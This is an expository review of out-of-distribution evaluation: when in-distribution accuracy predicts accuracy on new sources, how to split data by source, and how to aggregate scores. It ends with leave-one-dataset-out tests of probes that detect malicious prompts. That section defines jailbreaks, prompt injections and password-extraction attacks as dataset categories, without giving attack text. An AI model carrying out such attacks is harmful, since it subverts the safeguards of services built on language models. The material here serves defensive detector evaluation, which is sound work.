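Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, looked at many more sources. They took pretrained image networks of nine designs, trained them further on each of 36 datasets, and compared ID and OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets. They saw four patterns:

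- **A rising curve or line.** This appeared on almost every pair that involved the same kinds of object in different styles, such as photographs and clip art.
- **A vertical line**, where models had nearly the same ID accuracy but different OOD accuracy. This was the usual result for images of the back seats of different car models, and they found it on Camelyon17 too.
- **A horizontal line**, where no model did well on the new source.
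- **A shapeless cloud.** Wildlife photographs from different camera locations gave either this or a horizontal line.

They then computed the rank correlation between ID and OOD error for each pair of sources. The average, with each kind of task weighted equally, was 0.49. If a single pair had that correlation, the model with the better ID score would also score better on the new source about two times in three, under the same normal assumption as before. Few pairs have a correlation near 0.49, because the average mixes pairs that show a near-perfect linear relation with pairs that show none.

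Among the measures Wenzel and colleagues compared, in-distribution (ID) error was the best predictor of out-of-distribution (OOD) error. Error on artificially corrupted ID images had an average correlation of 0.44 with OOD error, but it added almost no information beyond plain ID error. They never found a trend in which OOD accuracy fell as ID accuracy rose, and they advised people who want better OOD accuracy to concentrate on reducing ID error.

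### Falling lines

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, disagreed with that advice. They returned to Camelyon17 with ten networks that differed only in their random seed. They retrained only the last layer of each network, a linear classifier, using ten new seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each seed. This gave 1,000 ordinarily trained classifiers.

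They also trained 24,000 more classifiers with a method meant to produce variety. It trains 24 classifiers at once and adds a penalty to the loss when two of them respond to the same features. Some of these classifiers do worse on the training source than ordinarily trained ones, but together they cover a much wider range of ID and OOD scores.

For nearly all ten networks, training the ordinary classifiers for longer raised in-distribution (ID) accuracy and lowered out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, though only over a narrow range. The pattern was clearer among the diversified classifiers, where OOD accuracy first rose with ID accuracy, then peaked and fell as ID accuracy approached its maximum.

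Teney and colleagues then tried five other datasets, using ordinary training and some standard variations on it, and report inverse patterns on four. The results are quite uneven:

- On abstracts of research preprints, which a small language model sorted into 172 subjects, there was a clear trade-off between accuracy in the training years and in other years.
- On Waterbirds, a set of artificial composites of birds and backgrounds, the trade-off was also clear. But the designers of this dataset deliberately reversed the link between bird and background in the test images.
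- On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, it was pronounced when they retrained the whole language model and minimal when they retrained only its last layer.
- On school yearbook portraits from different periods, the line mostly rose, with a slight trade-off among the best models.
- On hospital records, where the task is to predict whether a patient will soon return, the line mostly rose, and the best models by ID score were at or close to the best by OOD score.

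Camelyon17 and the preprint abstracts are the strongest cases, since nobody built the reversal into them. The hospital records are lists of diagnosis and treatment codes, so of the six they are the most like the feature tables that many security detectors use. The ID score was a good guide to the score on new data there, but one dataset is weak evidence. Teney and colleagues say that it is difficult to estimate how frequent inverse patterns are.

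They also prove that a trade-off can arise in a simple linear model. Some features relate to the target in the same way in every source. Each spurious feature equals the target plus noise, and the amount of noise depends on the source. If that amount changes enough between sources, adding a spurious feature lowers the model's ID loss but raises its OOD loss.

A simple example shows how much a source must change before a feature that helped in training starts to hurt. Suppose the target y equals a core feature x plus unpredictable noise with a variance of 1. A model that uses x alone has a mean squared error of 1 in every source. Now add a feature s that equals y plus its own noise, which has a variance of 0.25 in the training source. The best combination of x and s in that source is 0.2x + 0.8s, which cuts the error to 0.2. In a new source where the noise in s has variance v, the same combination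 has an error of 0.04 + 0.64v. At v = 1, four times the training variance, the error is 0.68, still lower than with x alone. Above v = 1.5, the combination has a higher error than x alone, and at v = 4 its error is 2.6.

When OOD scores fall as ID scores rise, the pattern also depends on which models are compared. On Camelyon17, methods that build in extra knowledge of the task have beaten both the best ID score and the best OOD score that Teney and colleagues obtained.

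### Did earlier studies look at the wrong models?

Wenzel and colleagues saw no falling lines in 172 pairs, which Teney and colleagues attribute to the choice of models. Teney's group returned to their own Camelyon17 results, kept only the classifiers that had trained for the full ten passes, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling lines disappeared, leaving a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported.

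The same thing happens whenever researchers keep only the models with the best ID scores before looking at OOD scores. In one benchmark that Teney and colleagues criticise, the developers tuned every method for ID accuracy, reached 98–99% with all of them, and reported no correlation between ID and OOD performance. With so little variation in ID accuracy, a correlation would have been very hard to detect. Selecting models by ID score also discards any with lower ID accuracy but a higher OOD score, which are the models that would reveal a trade-off.

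This is a good objection to studies that kept only fully trained models, but it does not account for the rising lines. Miller and colleagues scored networks after every pass through the training data, and on CIFAR-10, the satellite images and several other sources, the partly trained networks lay on the same rising line as the fully trained ones. They did not deliberately produce unusual classifiers, which might still lie off the line. That possibility makes little difference to someone choosing among ordinarily trained models on sources like these.

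Teney and colleagues suggest that the pattern depends on the severity of the shift. Mild shifts give rising lines, larger ones give vertical or falling lines, and extreme ones give horizontal lines because nothing useful carries over. They call this ordering informal, and it is hard to test without a measure of severity that is independent of the models' performance. Severity seems to depend on how far the new source weakens or reverses the features that training rewarded, and the fog result suggests that visible difference is the wrong way to measure it.

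### Do the benchmarks test for shortcuts?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the rising lines are a sign of unsuitable benchmarks. Many researchers had taken them as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. The paper derives conditions under which a change of source exposes a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading OOD datasets they audited still showed accuracy on the line. By their account, a training method that does no better than ordinary training on these datasets has not been tested fairly, because relying on shortcuts never lowers a model's score on them.

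In *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, Salaudeen had earlier stated the main condition, which is that the new source must reverse the shortcut or make it noisy enough. This matches the three-cue example, where using the date lowered accuracy only if the date was right less than half the time in the new source. Scores on familiar and new data can therefore rise together even when models rely heavily on shortcuts, as long as the shortcuts remain somewhat useful in the new source.

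Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example of a shortcut that would not remain useful. In one collection of chest X-rays, images of collapsed lungs often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. The article recommends that researchers studying this kind of failure prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line.

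That advice is sensible for comparing methods meant to resist shortcuts, but using such benchmarks to estimate how often reversals occur would be circular, because their datasets were chosen for having ID scores that are a poor guide. A developer who wants to know what will happen at the next hospital needs a representative sample of hospitals, whether or not their scores fall on a line with the ID scores.

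Even when accuracy on a new source rises with ID accuracy, a model with higher ID accuracy can do worse on part of that source. Suppose filter A beats filter B on ID data, and the new source has 600 newsletters and 400 personal messages. A is right on 80% of the newsletters and B on 85%. A is right on 95% of the personal messages and B on 75%. Overall, A is right on 86% of the messages and B on 81%, even though B is better on the newsletters, which make up most of the mail.

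In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for such groups in standard benchmarks. They trained 710 to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which OOD examples each model got right. They then used an optimisation method, OODSelect, to search for a subset of a given size on which ID and OOD accuracy had the lowest possible correlation. The table shows the largest subsets on which that correlation was below −0.3.

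| Task | OOD examples | Largest subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one unseen hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Camelyon17, another unseen hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Everyday objects, four photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Wildlife cameras, four locations | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
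| Objects in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was −0.60 on the subset and 0.86 over all the OOD images, so including the other 23% of images was enough to make it positive. Patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs were more common in the subset than in the full data.

A search this flexible could find a falling line by chance, so the researchers selected each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. On the X-rays, the result held even when the two groups used different kinds of network, though its strength changed. Random subsets still showed a rising line. The examples that models most often got wrong showed almost no correlation, so mislabelled or very hard images don't explain the result.

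Still, OODSelect picked these examples because they reverse the ranking. The result shows that a source made up of such examples would reverse it, but not that any real hospital or website resembles such a source. The warning is stronger where the subset is most of the data, as with the X-rays, than where it is only 6% of the data.

These plots also depend heavily on the experiment. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 on the same wildlife photographs where Wenzel and colleagues saw horizontal lines and clouds. Wenzel and colleagues had trained their networks on one camera location at a time, while Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues trained theirs on three locations together. A stable correlation also required many models, 610 for the hospital slides in Camelyon17, so a plot of those slides with only a few dozen models could easily be misleading.

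The evidence on text is thinner than on images. The 710 models for CivilComments were language models from the BERT to GPT-2 generation, which are small and old by current standards. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges the assumption that scores on OOD datasets reflect the failures a model would show in use. It studies models that answer questions about a text, and compares their OOD scores with their reliance on specific known shortcuts. A model that relies on a shortcut will score well on both the familiar and the new data if both contain that shortcut.

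The term "in-distribution" is hard to apply to large pretrained models. When Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested image-and-text models on five of the image tasks without training them on the data, ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected subsets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the experiment trained the models on neither set of images, and the models may already have seen both, since many of the images are public.

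### Estimating accuracy without labels

Checking whether ID and OOD accuracy follow a line for a new source normally requires labels from that source, which are often expensive. Baek and colleagues found a way to check with unlabelled data by measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which two models make the same prediction, right or wrong. Across pairs of neural networks, ID and OOD agreement followed a line on the probit scale whenever accuracy did, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Where accuracy fit a line poorly, as on Camelyon17 (R² of 0.26), agreement did too (0.23).

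Researchers can therefore estimate OOD accuracy by running several networks on labelled ID data and unlabelled OOD data, fitting a line through the networks' agreements, and applying that line to each network's ID accuracy. For ImageNet and ImageNet-V2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274, so a network with 75% accuracy on ImageNet should score about 65% on ImageNet-V2. The line through the real accuracies gives about 63%, so the estimate is about two points too high.

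A refined version also uses how much each network agrees with the others on the new data. For every pair of networks h and h′, it assumes that on the probit scale

average OOD accuracy = OOD agreement + a × (average ID accuracy − ID agreement)

where the averages are over the two networks and a is the slope of the agreement line. Each pair gives one equation, and the only unknowns are the networks' OOD accuracies. Three networks give three equations, which is enough to solve for all three, and with more networks the method finds the best overall fit. The networks can even be snapshots from a single training run, though the estimates are then slightly worse.

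The refined version was off by 1.3 percentage points on average for the satellite images, 2.1 for ImageNet-V2 and 3.9 for one reproduction of CIFAR-10. On Camelyon17 and the wildlife cameras, where agreement did not follow a tight line, it was off by about 5 points. The simpler method of taking a network's average confidence as its accuracy had a slightly smaller error on the wildlife cameras (4.5 points) but a much larger one on Camelyon17 (13.3) and ImageNet-V2 (66.2). An advantage of using agreement is that users can tell from a loose line that they should not trust the estimate.

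Baek and colleagues found that the slopes and intercepts of the agreement and accuracy lines matched only for neural networks. The lines differed for random forests, logistic regression and other older methods, so agreement can't be used to estimate their accuracy in the same way. This limitation matters for many detectors. Baek and colleagues also left falling lines for later study, so it is unclear whether the method would reveal the sort of reversal that Teney and colleagues found. Networks that share a shortcut may keep agreeing while all making the same mistakes.

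No method of this kind can account for concept shift. Suppose several intrusion detectors learned at the hospital in the earlier example that a nightly scan of every machine is routine. At a firm that runs no such scans, they would all still classify one as harmless. If the rest of the traffic were the same, their agreement and their estimated accuracy would be the same as at the hospital.

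## How should data be split so that the test source is new?

The most direct way to find out how a classifier will do on a new source is to test it on labelled examples from a source not used to build it. Collecting such examples is expensive, so most researchers imitate a new source by holding back part of the data they already have. The meaning of the test score depends on which part they hold back. The table lists six designs, roughly from least to most strict.

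| Design | What is new in the test data | What can still leak | Cost with k sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | Individual examples | Near-copies and anything that identifies a source | One training, or one per fold |
| Split by group | Users, devices or attack campaigns | Anything the groups share, such as the way somebody collected them | The same, plus reliable group labels |
| Leave-one-source-out | A whole source | Copies and shared methods across sources | k trainings |
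| Leave-one-category-out | A whole type of attack | Traits that different types of attack share | One training per category |
| Train on one, test on another | Every source except the training source | Copies and shared methods across sources | k small trainings, k² tests |
| Separate collection | A source the developers did not have | Overlap with public data, repeated testing | One training, plus collecting and labelling |

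A random split puts examples from every source on both sides, so it measures accuracy on more data from the same mixture and can't expose shortcuts that rely on identifying the source. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) measured how misleading a random split can be, using 103,438 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from five sources in China, the United States and Europe. They set aside each source in turn, estimated the AUC by four-fold cross-validation on the other four, and then tested on the source set aside. For each of the four kinds of model they tried, the estimate was too high by an average of between 0.04 and 0.11.

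A group split keeps all the examples from one user, device or attack campaign on the same side of the split. This stops near-identical messages from one phishing campaign appearing in both the training and test sets. In *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), a model that recognises physical activities from phone and watch sensors scored 93.4% in distribution and 84.4% on devices it had not trained on. For a model that recognises signed words in videos, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 53.4% with new signers.

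Group splits need reliable identifiers, which are often missing. Leinonen and colleagues could not check for repeat patients in four of their five sources because the data had no patient numbers. Keeping linked items together can also leave the folds with very different class proportions. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) gives the example of predicting protein structure, where each protein's amino acids must stay in one fold to avoid leaking information about that protein. Finally, splitting by user within one company reveals little about how a classifier would perform at another, because the new users share the company's mail servers and labelling policy with the old ones.

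Leave-one-source-out testing trains a model on all sources but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each source. When Leinonen and colleagues used it in place of four-fold cross-validation, the average error of the estimate was between −0.03 and 0.004. In theory the method slightly underestimates performance, because each test model is trained on one source fewer than the final model. Ordinary cross-validation has a similar bias that can be reduced by using more folds, but reducing it here requires more sources.

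Leave-one-category-out testing removes a whole type of attack from the training data, to test whether a detector can recognise a type it wasn't trained on. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, compared this with leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing for detectors of malicious prompts, which are inputs meant to make a language model misbehave. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of requests for harmful content. The detector caught about 71% of these requests under LODO, when it was trained on the other dataset of the pair, and about 45% when it was trained on neither. The two datasets resemble each other, so under LODO, training on one helped the detector recognise requests from the other.

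Removing a category does not always make the test harder. For two other types of attack, the designs gave results within about a point of each other. On one collection of malicious emails, accuracy rose by about ten points when Fomin also removed the other datasets of the same type.

In a full matrix design, researchers train one classifier on each source and test it on every source, as Pajola and colleagues did with eight email corpora. The cells on the diagonal, where the training and test sources are the same, are ordinary ID tests. The other cells show how well a classifier trained on one source works on another. These classifiers usually score lower than one trained on several sources together. *Cross-cohort gut microbiome associations with immune checkpoint inhibitor response in advanced melanoma*, a study of whether gut bacteria predict how patients respond to a cancer treatment, used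 both the matrix and leave-one-dataset-out testing. Filling in only a few cells takes less work, but the results then depend on which datasets are chosen. *False Sense of Security* (2025) did this with detectors of malicious prompts, training them on one harmless and one malicious dataset and testing them on three others.

The strictest test uses data collected separately, ideally after the developers finished the classifier. It can expose mistakes that all the original sources share. Such tests are rare. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 40 of 213 studies (18.8%) tested on an independent dataset. Most of those 40 used another public benchmark, sometimes a different edition of the one they had trained on, and few used scans from separate hospitals.

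Labelling is a large part of the work of building a test set from a new source. If 1% of a company's mail is malicious, a random sample needs about 20,000 messages to include 200 malicious ones, and somebody has to label them all. The test set stops being new once developers have tested on it several times and adjusted the classifier in response. Where attacks change over time, as malware does, the test data should also be newer than the training data.

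### Leave-one-source-out, step by step

Let D₁, …, D_k be the sources and M a measure such as accuracy. The score for source i is

Sᵢ = M(f₋ᵢ, Dᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is a classifier trained on every source except Dᵢ. The full procedure is as follows.

1. Decide what counts as a source, and merge datasets that share an origin.
2. Apply one labelling policy to all the sources.
3. Search for near-duplicates across sources, for example by comparing numerical summaries of the texts.
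4. For each source i:
   - Delete from the other sources every example that has a near-duplicate in Dᵢ.
   - Fit all preprocessing on the remaining training data.
   - Choose the settings and the threshold using only these data.
   - Train f₋ᵢ, run it once on Dᵢ and record the result.
5. Report all k scores, then train the final classifier on all the sources.

Datasets from the same collection should be merged before the split, because a model trained on one and tested on another isn't being tested on a new source. Fomin merged the Gandalf and Mosscap datasets, which both contain attempts to extract a password from a model given the same instructions to protect it. Leinonen and colleagues also merged ECG databases that came from the same place.

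Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts in the collection were exact copies across datasets, all of them harmless. The paper states that LODO eliminates this leak, but when one dataset is left out, copies of its prompts remain in the others. Because the copies are all harmless, they probably make false positive rates look slightly too low.

Preprocessing covers everything a developer works out from the data before training, such as the vocabulary, the averages used to scale each feature, and the rule for filling in missing values. If the test source contributes to any of these, it is no longer entirely new. The ECG study has a small leak of this kind. One hospital had not recorded whether its abnormal ECGs showed the heart's normal rhythm, so the researchers filled in that label with a model fitted to the other four sources. When one of those four served as the test source, some of the training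 labels depended on it. The leak affected one label out of 17, so it probably made little difference.

### An example in which the winner changes

The numbers in this example are invented. A bank, a university and a shop have each labelled a collection of their own mail. A developer compares a word filter, which uses all the text of a message, with a link filter, which uses only the destinations of its links. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy of the word filter, then of the link filter. Where the training and test sources are the same, the developer tests on a random sample of messages kept out of training.

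| Trained on | Tested on bank | Tested on university | Tested on shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 98 / 93 | 74 / 84 | 81 / 86 |
| University | 70 / 82 | 97 / 91 | 77 / 85 |
| Shop | 79 / 85 | 72 / 68 | 99 / 92 |
| The other two sources | 80 / 87 | 76 / 85 | 84 / 88 |

On random splits of the three sources, the word filter scores higher every time, averaging 98% against 92% for the link filter. The link filter does better when the training and test sources differ, averaging 81.7% across the six cells against 75.5% for the word filter. It also scores higher in the leave-one-source-out tests in the last row, by 86.7% to 80%. The link filter is therefore the better choice for a fourth organisation, provided that the organisation differs from these three about as much as they differ from one another.

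A single cell can mislead a developer about which filter to choose. The link filter does worse than the word filter when both are trained on the shop's mail and tested on the university's, so a developer who tried only that pair would choose the word filter. The diagonal cells, where the training and test sources match, help explain low scores elsewhere in the same column. Both filters score above 90% on the university's mail after training on it, so the lower scores come from the change of source and not from the difficulty of that mail. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) made the same comparison in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* by training reference models on the test hospital's own data.

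Economists have found a similar reversal. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022) compared ways of predicting how people choose between risky options. Flexible machine-learning models generally had lower errors on new data from their training domain, but two standard economic theories, expected utility theory and cumulative prospect theory, did better when fitted in one domain and tested in another.

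### Combining the scores

Developers often want one number per classifier, but which classifier ranks highest can depend on how they summarise the scores. Suppose a third filter has leave-one-source-out scores of 93% on the bank's mail, 73% on the university's and 95% on the shop's (again, these numbers are invented). The bank's test set has 8,000 messages and the other two have 1,000 each.

| Summary | Link filter | Third filter |
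|---|---|---|
| Mean over sources | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| Worst source | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| Pooled over messages | 86.9% | 91.2% |

The mean counts every source equally, so it is the natural estimate for a new source picked at random. The worst-source score suits a developer who needs the classifier to work on every source, but it depends on a single source and tends to fall as more sources are added. Reporting the score for each source lets readers see that the third filter does poorly on the university source.

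The pooled score mostly reflects the largest dataset, which may be large only because it was easy to collect. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem in fake-news detection in *Where Detectors Fail*. One Chinese collection of 9,074 items has 2,615 about society and 236 about science. A detector could misclassify every science item and lose only 2.6 points of pooled accuracy. Feng and colleagues therefore aim to minimise the average expected loss across topics, weighting all nine equally.

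With F1, averaging and pooling can differ for a second reason, because F1 is not a simple average over examples. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with one fold of 10 cases and another of 90. Averaging the two folds' scores gives an accuracy of 85.0% and an F1 of 73.3%, while pooling the cases gives 81.0% and 79.6%. These differences are larger than many of the improvements that researchers report for new methods.

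AUC compares malicious inputs with benign ones, so it is undefined for a source with only one class. Of the 17 sources in Fomin's study, six are entirely malicious and five entirely benign. At a given threshold, a researcher can report only the true positive rate for the malicious sources and only the false positive rate for the benign ones. The problem also occurs outside security. In *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* (2026), nine of the 60 combinations of a person and an exercise lacked one or both labels.

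A common way around this is to pool the scores from all the rounds and compute a single AUC. But each round has its own classifier, and a score of 0.6 from one may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space* points out that pooling assumes the classifiers are calibrated, meaning that about 60% of the examples with a score of 0.6 are positive.

Pooling scores from different test sources can distort the AUC. Suppose that sources A and B are the same size, and that A is 80% malicious and B is 20% malicious. A classifier trained on one source and tested on the other gives every message the same score, the malicious share of its training data. Messages in A therefore get 0.2 and messages in B get 0.8. Within each source all the scores are tied, so the AUC is 0.5, as it should be for a useless classifier. After pooling, the AUC is 0.2, because most of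 the malicious messages have the lower score and most of the benign ones have the higher score.

*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026) found a milder version of this in models that infer facts about readers from their eye movements. With shuffled labels there is nothing to learn, so the AUC should average 0.5. In telling native from non-native readers, the pooled AUC averaged 0.41 when the folds had unequal class shares and 0.48 to 0.49 when they were balanced. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) calls pooling "very risky" and recommends comparing only scores from the same round.

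That advice is hard to follow when most sources have a single class. By Fomin's class counts, only about 2% of the prompt pairs behind the study's pooled AUC come from the same dataset. The other 98% compare scores from two different detectors. Any two of these detectors share 15 of their 16 training datasets, so their scores are probably fairly comparable. Even so, the pooled AUC depends much more on how the detectors' scores differ from one dataset to another than on how well they separate attacks from harmless prompts within a dataset.

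Averaging the AUCs of the mixed sources avoids such comparisons but discards the other sources. It also doesn't show whether a single threshold would work for all of them. *When Does Exercise-Specific Joint Selection Help?* concludes that neither version is always right for deployment, so reporting both makes sense.

### Why more examples can't replace more sources

Suppose a filter's accuracy varies between sources with a standard deviation of 10 points around a mean of 80%, and a developer has five sources with 10,000 messages each. The sampling error within each source is about 0.4 points, but the standard error of the mean over the five sources is 10/√5, or about 4.5 points. Collecting ten times as many messages from the same five sources would leave that standard error at about 4.5 points.

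Accuracy on the next source is less certain than the mean, because that source will have its own deviation. If accuracies follow a normal distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the next source is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where s is the standard deviation observed over k sources and t comes from Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For s = 10, this is about ±30 points with five sources and ±21 points with twenty. The first interval runs from 50% to 110%, so the normal assumption is clearly rough, but five sources evidently leave a lot of room for surprises.

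A simpler argument does not need that assumption. Suppose the k known sources and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Then the chance that the next source has the lowest score is 1/(k + 1), ignoring ties. With five known sources that is one in six, and with 19 it is 5%. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes confidence intervals for a model's error in a new domain that also rely on exchangeability. Exchangeability fails if, for example, a company buys a detector because its traffic is unusual.

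Both calculations are also simplifications, because the classifiers in different rounds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. Bengio and Grandvalet (2003) proved in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* that no single formula gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of the k-fold cross-validation score for every distribution. *Multiple-source cross-validation* (2013) presents variance estimators for the case where each fold is a whole source.

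The uncertainty was large in the ECG results. For one neural network, the leave-one-source-out estimate was off by only 0.006 on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of 0.14. A shortage of examples does not explain this spread, because the smallest of the five sources had more than 6,000 recordings.

### Choosing a model without using the test source

Developers usually try many settings, such as different learning rates or training lengths, and keep the best. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a training method is incomplete without a rule for making this choice. It describes three rules, each with its own assumption about the new source.

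Under pooled validation, the developer holds back part of every training source, combines these parts and picks the setting with the highest accuracy on the combined data. This takes one training run per setting. The method assumes that the new source resembles the training sources, and in the example with the three organisations it would lead the developer to pick the word filter.

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) criticise this rule in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*. They consider how much a model's learned features differ between the training sources and the new source, and prove that requiring a lower error on the training sources can never reduce the smallest achievable difference. They conclude that lowering the training error conflicts with reducing this difference. That is slightly stronger than what they prove, since the smallest difference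 might stay the same.

The alternative picks the model with the lowest value of 0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × a measure of how much the training sources differ. In tests of 12 training methods on three image datasets, it chose a better model than pooled validation for seven, eight and nine of the methods, respectively. In the other cases it was sometimes much worse, with one method falling from 86.4% to 82.0%.

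A developer can instead select settings using held-out training sources. The developer trains each setting several times, leaving out a different training source each time, and picks the setting with the best average score on the sources left out. The developer then retrains that setting on all the training sources. The assumption is that the training sources and the new source come from a common population of sources. A developer using this rule would choose the link filter, but would have to train each setting as many times as there are training sources. Zhang and colleagues tried a version that needs only one training per setting because it reserves one hospital for selection. The choice then depends on that single hospital, and the model can't learn from its data.

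The remaining option is to pick the setting that scores highest on the test source itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle, because it relies on labels that a developer would not have for a new source. Suppose that 20 settings each average 80% over many sources, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sources. The best of the 20 on any given test source will score about 85.6% there on average. On the next source, that setting will average 80% like the others, so its score on the first source overestimates how well it will do on a new one.

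In four image experiments in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), selecting models on the test source instead of by pooled validation raised accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. This advantage is small, but many of the training methods compared this way also differ by about a point. It shrank by 35 to 79% when the same setting had to be used for three test sources. The advantage can be much larger when the training sources are misleading. On Colored MNIST, where the link between colour and label reverses in the test source, most of the gains from special training methods vanished when models were not selected on the test source.

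Oracle scores are still useful for showing what a method could achieve with a better selection rule, as long as they are clearly labelled. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend such labelling and also limiting access to the test source. In their own experiments, they let each method query the test source 20 times, once per setting, but not use it to decide when to stop training. A paper can also use different selection rules for different datasets. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) used pooled validation for three datasets, a separate validation source for two and the test source for another two, so only the scores on the last two are oracle scores.

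Researchers can easily use an oracle by accident. The detectors in Fomin's study use activations from one layer of a language model. For several of the language models, Fomin chose that layer by its average accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the reported LODO scores may be slightly too high.

Nested splitting prevents this by running one leave-one-source-out test inside another:

1. Set one source aside as the test source.
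2. Run a leave-one-source-out test of every setting on the remaining k − 1 sources, and pick the setting with the best average.
3. Retrain that setting on all k − 1 sources and test it once on the source set aside.
4. Repeat until every source has been the test source, and report the k scores.

With k sources and m settings, this takes k × (m(k − 1) + 1) trainings, or 405 for five sources and 20 settings. That is practical for a logistic regression, which trains in minutes, but can be impractical for a large neural network. Having few sources is also a problem, because with only three, the inner test can train on only one source at a time. Different rounds may select different settings, so the k scores measure the whole procedure, including the selection, rather than any one setting. To build the classifier for use, the developer repeats the selection step on all k sources, then trains on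 all of them with the selected setting.

### When held-out datasets are a poor substitute for real use

Even a careful split only measures performance on sources like those in the collection. Fomin warns that if datasets share a method of construction, LODO underestimates how much performance drops in real use. Suppose several research groups use the same language model to write their attack prompts. A detector could learn that model's style and do well on every held-out dataset, but miss attacks written by people.

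A held-out dataset can also underestimate how well a detector will do in use, because it may have an odd format that no customer's traffic has. As a check, Fomin suggests training a classifier to identify which dataset an example came from. If it can't distinguish two datasets, they probably should not count as two sources. If it can, they differ in some way, but the difference may not affect accuracy, as with the artificial fog in Miller and colleagues' experiments.

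A set of held-out sources may also test only one kind of change. Ye and colleagues distinguish diversity shift, where the new source has features that the training sources lack, from correlation shift, where familiar features have a different relation to the label. Drawings are a diversity shift for a model trained on photographs, and the reversed colours in Colored MNIST are a correlation shift. Most of the datasets they measured had mainly one kind of shift, and most training methods beat ordinary training on no more than one of the two. A mail filter could therefore pass tests on several new formats without being tested on a source where one of its shortcuts reverses.

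Pretraining data may include the held-out data or something close to it. Yu and colleagues took a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs and trained it further on pictures of everyday objects in several styles. Retraining only the last layer gave 67.9% accuracy on unseen styles, while retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. They take this as a sign that much of the accuracy came from ImageNet rather than the training sources. For several networks pretrained without labels, retraining the whole network worked better than retraining only the last layer.

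Yu and colleagues call this a leak of test information, which is a fair description when the aim is to compare training methods. For a detector in use, pretraining is a real advantage if the pretraining data cover the detector's inputs as well as they cover the test data. That may not be true of a mail filter built on a language model, because the pretraining data may include the public test corpora but are unlikely to include a company's private mail.

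## What happens when detectors of malicious prompts meet a new dataset?

Many services built on language models screen incoming prompts for attacks. Some use a guardrail model, usually a language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Others use a probe, a small classifier that takes as input the language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a prompt. Developers train both kinds of detector largely on public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless prompts.

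Fomin ran leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) tests of probes on 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Some of the malicious prompts are direct requests for harmful content. Others are jailbreaks, which use role play or other framing to get around a model's refusals; prompt injections, which are meant to replace the model's instructions and are often placed inside an email or a tool's output; and extraction attacks, which are meant to obtain a secret such as a password. Each probe was a logistic regression on a language model's activations at one layer, taken near the end of the prompt.

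| Language model | AUC, five-fold cross-validation | AUC, LODO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The Qwen-3.5-4B probe led the Llama probe by 0.002 in cross-validation but trailed it by 0.067 under LODO. A lead of 0.002 is tiny, and the cross-validation scores of all four probes were too close to separate them. A developer who relied on those scores would have had no reason to avoid the two probes that did much worse on new datasets.

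### Large differences between datasets

Six of the datasets come with official test sets, so Fomin could compare the Llama probe's accuracy on new prompts from a dataset used in training with its accuracy on a dataset left out of training entirely.

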